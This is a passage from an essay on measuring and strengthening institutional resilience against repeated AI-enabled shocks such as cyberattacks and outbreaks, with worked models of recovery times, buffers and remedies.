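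Scores from before a shock may also be poor predictors of performance. Much of the framework's health data comes from the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per head than many countries ranked well below them. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues later found that, after adjusting for age and unreported deaths, higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths. The index may therefore be useful, but researchers needed data from a pandemic to test it.

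The framework's main limitation for the claim about compounding shocks is that it describes a single moment. Two countries could have the same score while one is rebuilding its buffers and the other is depleting them.

### Warning signs before a threshold

Critical slowing down, the slower recovery of a system near a threshold, would be a more direct warning. But recovery rates are extremely hard to measure in real systems, according to *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, so researchers look for two traces of them in ordinary records. One is autocorrelation, or how closely each reading resembles the last. It rises because a system that recovers slowly is still affected by last week's trouble. The other is variance, the size of the fluctuations, which rises because new disturbances pile up on old ones. In the simplest model, with recovery rate r, time t between readings and random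 disturbances of strength σ,

autocorrelation = e^(−rt)

variance = σ² / (2r)

The variance doubles if the recovery rate halves, but it also doubles if a hospital suffers twice as many minor attacks and recovers as fast as before. More AI-enabled attacks could therefore produce this warning sign at institutions whose resilience hasn't changed.

*Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends checking that both measures rise together, because a single large shock can raise the variance alone. This check helps, but Hastings and colleagues point out that correlated disturbances can raise both measures without any loss of resilience. That is a concern for cyberattacks, which often come in clusters.

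The signals also require long records. Suppose the recovery rate halves, and we want the measured change to be at least twice its standard error. We would need one record from before the change and one from after, each about 70 times as long as the system originally took to repair half of any damage. That is about five months in total for a website that repairs half of a disruption in a day, and 140 years for the model hospital, which takes a year. More frequent readings would barely help, because the hospital would not go through any more recoveries in that time.

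Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested the method on honeybee colonies. In simulations, the signals became statistically significant with 27 years of data, far more than beekeepers normally have. The signals also appeared in temperature records from real hives, but they barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better guide. The equivalent for a hospital would be to watch the length of the waiting list instead of the pattern of its fluctuations.

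Even a fairly good signal would raise many false alarms if few institutions were in danger. Suppose it appears in 80 per cent of hospital groups that are heading for a threshold and 20 per cent of those that aren't. If 5 groups in 100 are in danger, it flags 4 of them and 19 others, so more than four alarms in five are false. An institution that doesn't show the signal may still be in danger. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts of a complex system can hide the slowing of another part.

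The best evidence for these signals in human societies is still the Pueblo study by Scheffer and colleagues, but a government would have neither eight centuries of yearly data nor hindsight.

### Measurements that would test the claim

It would be simpler to record recoveries themselves. Three measurements would test the claim fairly directly:

| Measurement | How to take it | What would support the claim |
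|---|---|---|
| Recovery time after successive shocks | Weeks until the same service is back to 50 and 90 per cent of normal | Recovery takes longer each time, after shocks of similar size |
| Remaining buffers | Cash, spare staff hours, stock and backlog on the day a new shock arrives | Buffers are lower at the start of each shock |
| Overlap between recoveries | Number of recoveries still unfinished on a given day | The number keeps rising |

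This needs much less data than the warning signals. Suppose each shock makes the next recovery 10 per cent longer, while chance commonly makes a recovery 65 per cent longer or 40 per cent shorter than expected. By the same standard of proof as before, detecting the slowdown would take about eleven similar shocks at one hospital, or three at each of about 55 hospitals. A national health service could realistically collect the data for those 55 hospitals over some years.

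Overlap needs care, because it depends on two things:

average overlap = shocks per year × average recovery time in years

A hospital that has three shocks a year and takes four months to recover from each has, on average, one unfinished recovery at any given time. If the number of shocks doubles, the average rises to two, even if each recovery still takes four months. Premise 1 predicts more overlap from more frequent shocks, and premise 4 predicts it from slower recovery, so researchers should report both shock frequency and recovery time.

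An outside body should take the measurements. In *Below the Surface*, a study of the resilience of science, Sobkowicz (2026) warns that a measure stops being useful once people are judged by it. In Sobkowicz's example, nearly all research projects are declared successful in their final grant reports, because researchers, universities and funders all benefit from reporting success. If a government funded hospitals according to how quickly they recovered, some would probably report that they had recovered while patients were still waiting.

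Existing plans for monitoring AI mostly involve counting incidents. Several large AI companies have signed a European Union code under which they report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. That should help with premise 1, but a list of incidents doesn't show how long the victims took to recover.

### What each kind of remedy is worth

Some measures are useful whether or not moderate shocks compound to wear down institutions. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort them into those that avoid harmful uses of AI, those that defend against such uses, and those that remedy the harm afterwards. They argue that society will need these measures more as training costs fall, because restrictions on a few leading companies will then cover less of what people can do with AI.

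The critical interval, the shortest gap between shocks that the model hospital can withstand, puts rough numbers on the options. For 10-point shocks, the earlier formula gives these results:

| Change | Critical interval |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 years |
| Threshold at 60 points instead of 50 | 0.97 years |
| Repair twice as fast | 0.58 years |
| Shocks half as large | 0.58 years |
| Repair twice as fast and shocks half as large | 0.29 years |

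Halving the number of shocks helps about as much as either of the two middle changes, because it doubles the actual gap between shocks, while each of those changes halves the gap the hospital needs. For larger shocks, reducing their size helps most. The hospital needs 4 years between shocks of 30 points. Doubling the speed of repair cuts that to 2 years, and halving the size of the shocks cuts it to 1.8 years.

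The formula omits the cost of each remedy. It also treats all shocks alike, although a remedy that prevents one kind may do nothing about another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that disruption from AI may come as a cascade of different harms. This is a reason to favour faster repair, since a hospital can use spare staff and cash to recover from either an outbreak or a cyberattack.

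### Fewer and smaller shocks

Stolen passwords are a common way into a network. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that asking users for a second proof of identity cut the risk of an account break-in by more than 99 per cent. The attackers who halted Change Healthcare in 2024 got in through a portal without this protection. Few measures are as cheap, but skilled attackers have other ways in, so the number of moderate shocks would fall by much less than 99 per cent.

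Screening orders for synthetic DNA could prevent some engineered outbreaks. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them, then worked with suppliers to update the software. The updated versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. This is good evidence that defenders can fix such a weakness once they know about it, although an attacker may be able to keep trying until a design gets through.

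Staged software updates limit the damage from a common-cause failure. In 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent the update to 1 per cent of those computers first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for updates of this kind, although they make most customers wait longer for protection against new attacks.

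Manual fallback keeps part of a service going while the computers are down. When ransomware hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company refused to pay and ran its plants by hand. Its smelters stayed close to normal output, but output in its worst-affected division fell to about half of normal at first. The attack cost the company roughly $70 million.

Hospitals fall back on paper records during cyberattacks. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay found that American hospitals hit by ransomware treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. They estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Paper kept most of the work going but was not a full substitute. It also works only if staff practise using it, which takes time away from patients.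 The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on AI and essential services, makes the sensible point that effective measures will often have little to do with cybersecurity.

### Looser coupling and larger buffers

Loosening the links between systems reduces the damage and speeds up repair. In the earlier example of electricity and telecoms, links of 0.8 in both directions multiplied the damage by 2.8 and made repair take five times as long. Links of 0.4 multiply the damage by only 1.2 and make repair take 1.7 times as long. Longer-lasting batteries at telephone masts would be one way to loosen the links.

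Infrastructure systems can also be linked through their workers. Bengio and colleagues describe how airports in New York reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. An airport could not have solved that problem by spending more on its own recovery. To find such links in advance, the US Department of Energy is using AI to model how critical systems depend on each other, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

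Stockpiles are simple buffers, but someone has to refill them. The US government handed out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks. Masks also expire, so a stockpile costs money every year even if nobody uses it.

A little spare capacity greatly shortens recovery for an agency near its limit. In the queue model, an agency that can finish work on ten disasters a year and faces nine and a half takes two years on average to finish each one. With ten per cent more capacity, it can finish eleven a year, and the average falls by two thirds, to eight months. But some of the staff would then have nothing urgent to do in a quiet year, which makes them an obvious target for budget cuts.

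### Faster repair

After Hurricane Sandy, tens of thousands of electrical workers from across North America helped restore power to nearly all customers within about two weeks. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, Puerto Rico's electricity company waited about six weeks before asking mainland utilities for the same kind of help, and full restoration took 11 months. The delay explains only part of the difference, because Maria wrecked far more of the grid and the crews had to bring their equipment by sea. American electricity companies have a similar arrangement for cyberattacks, but an attack exploiting a flaw they all share would leave few of them free to help.

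Exercises are cheap, but governments often fail to act on the results. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 recommendations. By mid-2020 officials had completed only eight, partly because the government had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

Few exercises seem to test recovery from one shock during another. In such an exercise, hospital managers could spend a morning restoring records after a ransomware attack, then learn at lunchtime that thirty nurses have caught a new infection. They would have to decide which work to stop and whom to ask for help, knowing that neighbouring hospitals might be in the same position. No one has published a measurement of whether such exercises shorten later recoveries. A first step could be to run them at some hospitals and compare later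 recoveries there with those at other hospitals.

### AI as an aid to defence and repair

AI also speeds up defenders' work. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in time to stop attackers from exploiting it. The record rate of software patches in autumn 2026 suggests that such work has moved well beyond contests.

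Finding flaws sooner should reduce the number of successful attacks if victims install the patches. It helps less with recovery. Suppose a hospital takes 2 weeks to rebuild its computers after an attack and another 18 to clear its backlog. If AI halves the rebuilding time, the whole recovery takes 19 weeks instead of 20. To double the recovery rate, AI would also have to speed up the treatment of patients, or at least free enough staff from paperwork to speed it up.

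The same tools help attackers. It isn't clear which side gains more in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues cite a study finding that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

If repair relies on AI, a single outage could also disable both a service and the means of restoring it. Suppose AI doubles the model hospital's recovery rate, so that it can safely withstand a shock every 7 months. After some years without practice, staff working without AI repair damage at half the rate they once did. If the AI service is then unavailable for a long time, the hospital needs 28 months between shocks, twice as long as before it adopted AI. Regular practice without the AI, or a second system from another supplier, would reduce this risk but use up some of the savings.

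Pendleton and colleagues want American governments and companies to apply established resilience standards to AI now, before it is too embedded in infrastructure to change cheaply. They compare AI adoption today with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving their security monitoring. Lee runs a company that sells such monitoring, but the warning is consistent with the one from Pendleton and colleagues.

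### What governments have done

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures into those that resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples include vaccine stockpiles, backups kept offline and insurance that rewards safer practices. Most of the measures come from experience with other risks, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-enabled risks.

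Public spending aimed specifically at resilience to AI is small. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants, each worth at most £200,000, for projects that protect societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The European Union has set aside €36 million over three years for a reserve of security companies that can help after major cyberattacks. Governments spend far more on hospitals, power grids and ordinary emergency services, which also provide resilience to AI, so these sums understate total public spending on resilience.

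Much of the activity in the United States consists of proposals. In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition, a group of industrial security companies, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes another proposal, to put CISA in charge of protecting AI companies and data centres. CISA lost staff in 2025 and would need more to take this on.

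Organizations are likely to underinvest in resilience, because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. A water company that keeps spare pumps also protects the hospital down the road, but the hospital doesn't pay for them. Subsidies, rules or legal liability could correct this, but each would raise somebody's costs.

Talk of resilience could also lead people to expect too little of AI companies. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, note that the word can shift responsibility to the people who have to live with a technology. They adapt the country framework to score companies that supply AI agents, for instance on whether customers get tools for detecting failures and support in recovering from them. A water company can train its staff to run the plant by hand, but it depends on its supplier for an AI system that staff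 can safely switch off.
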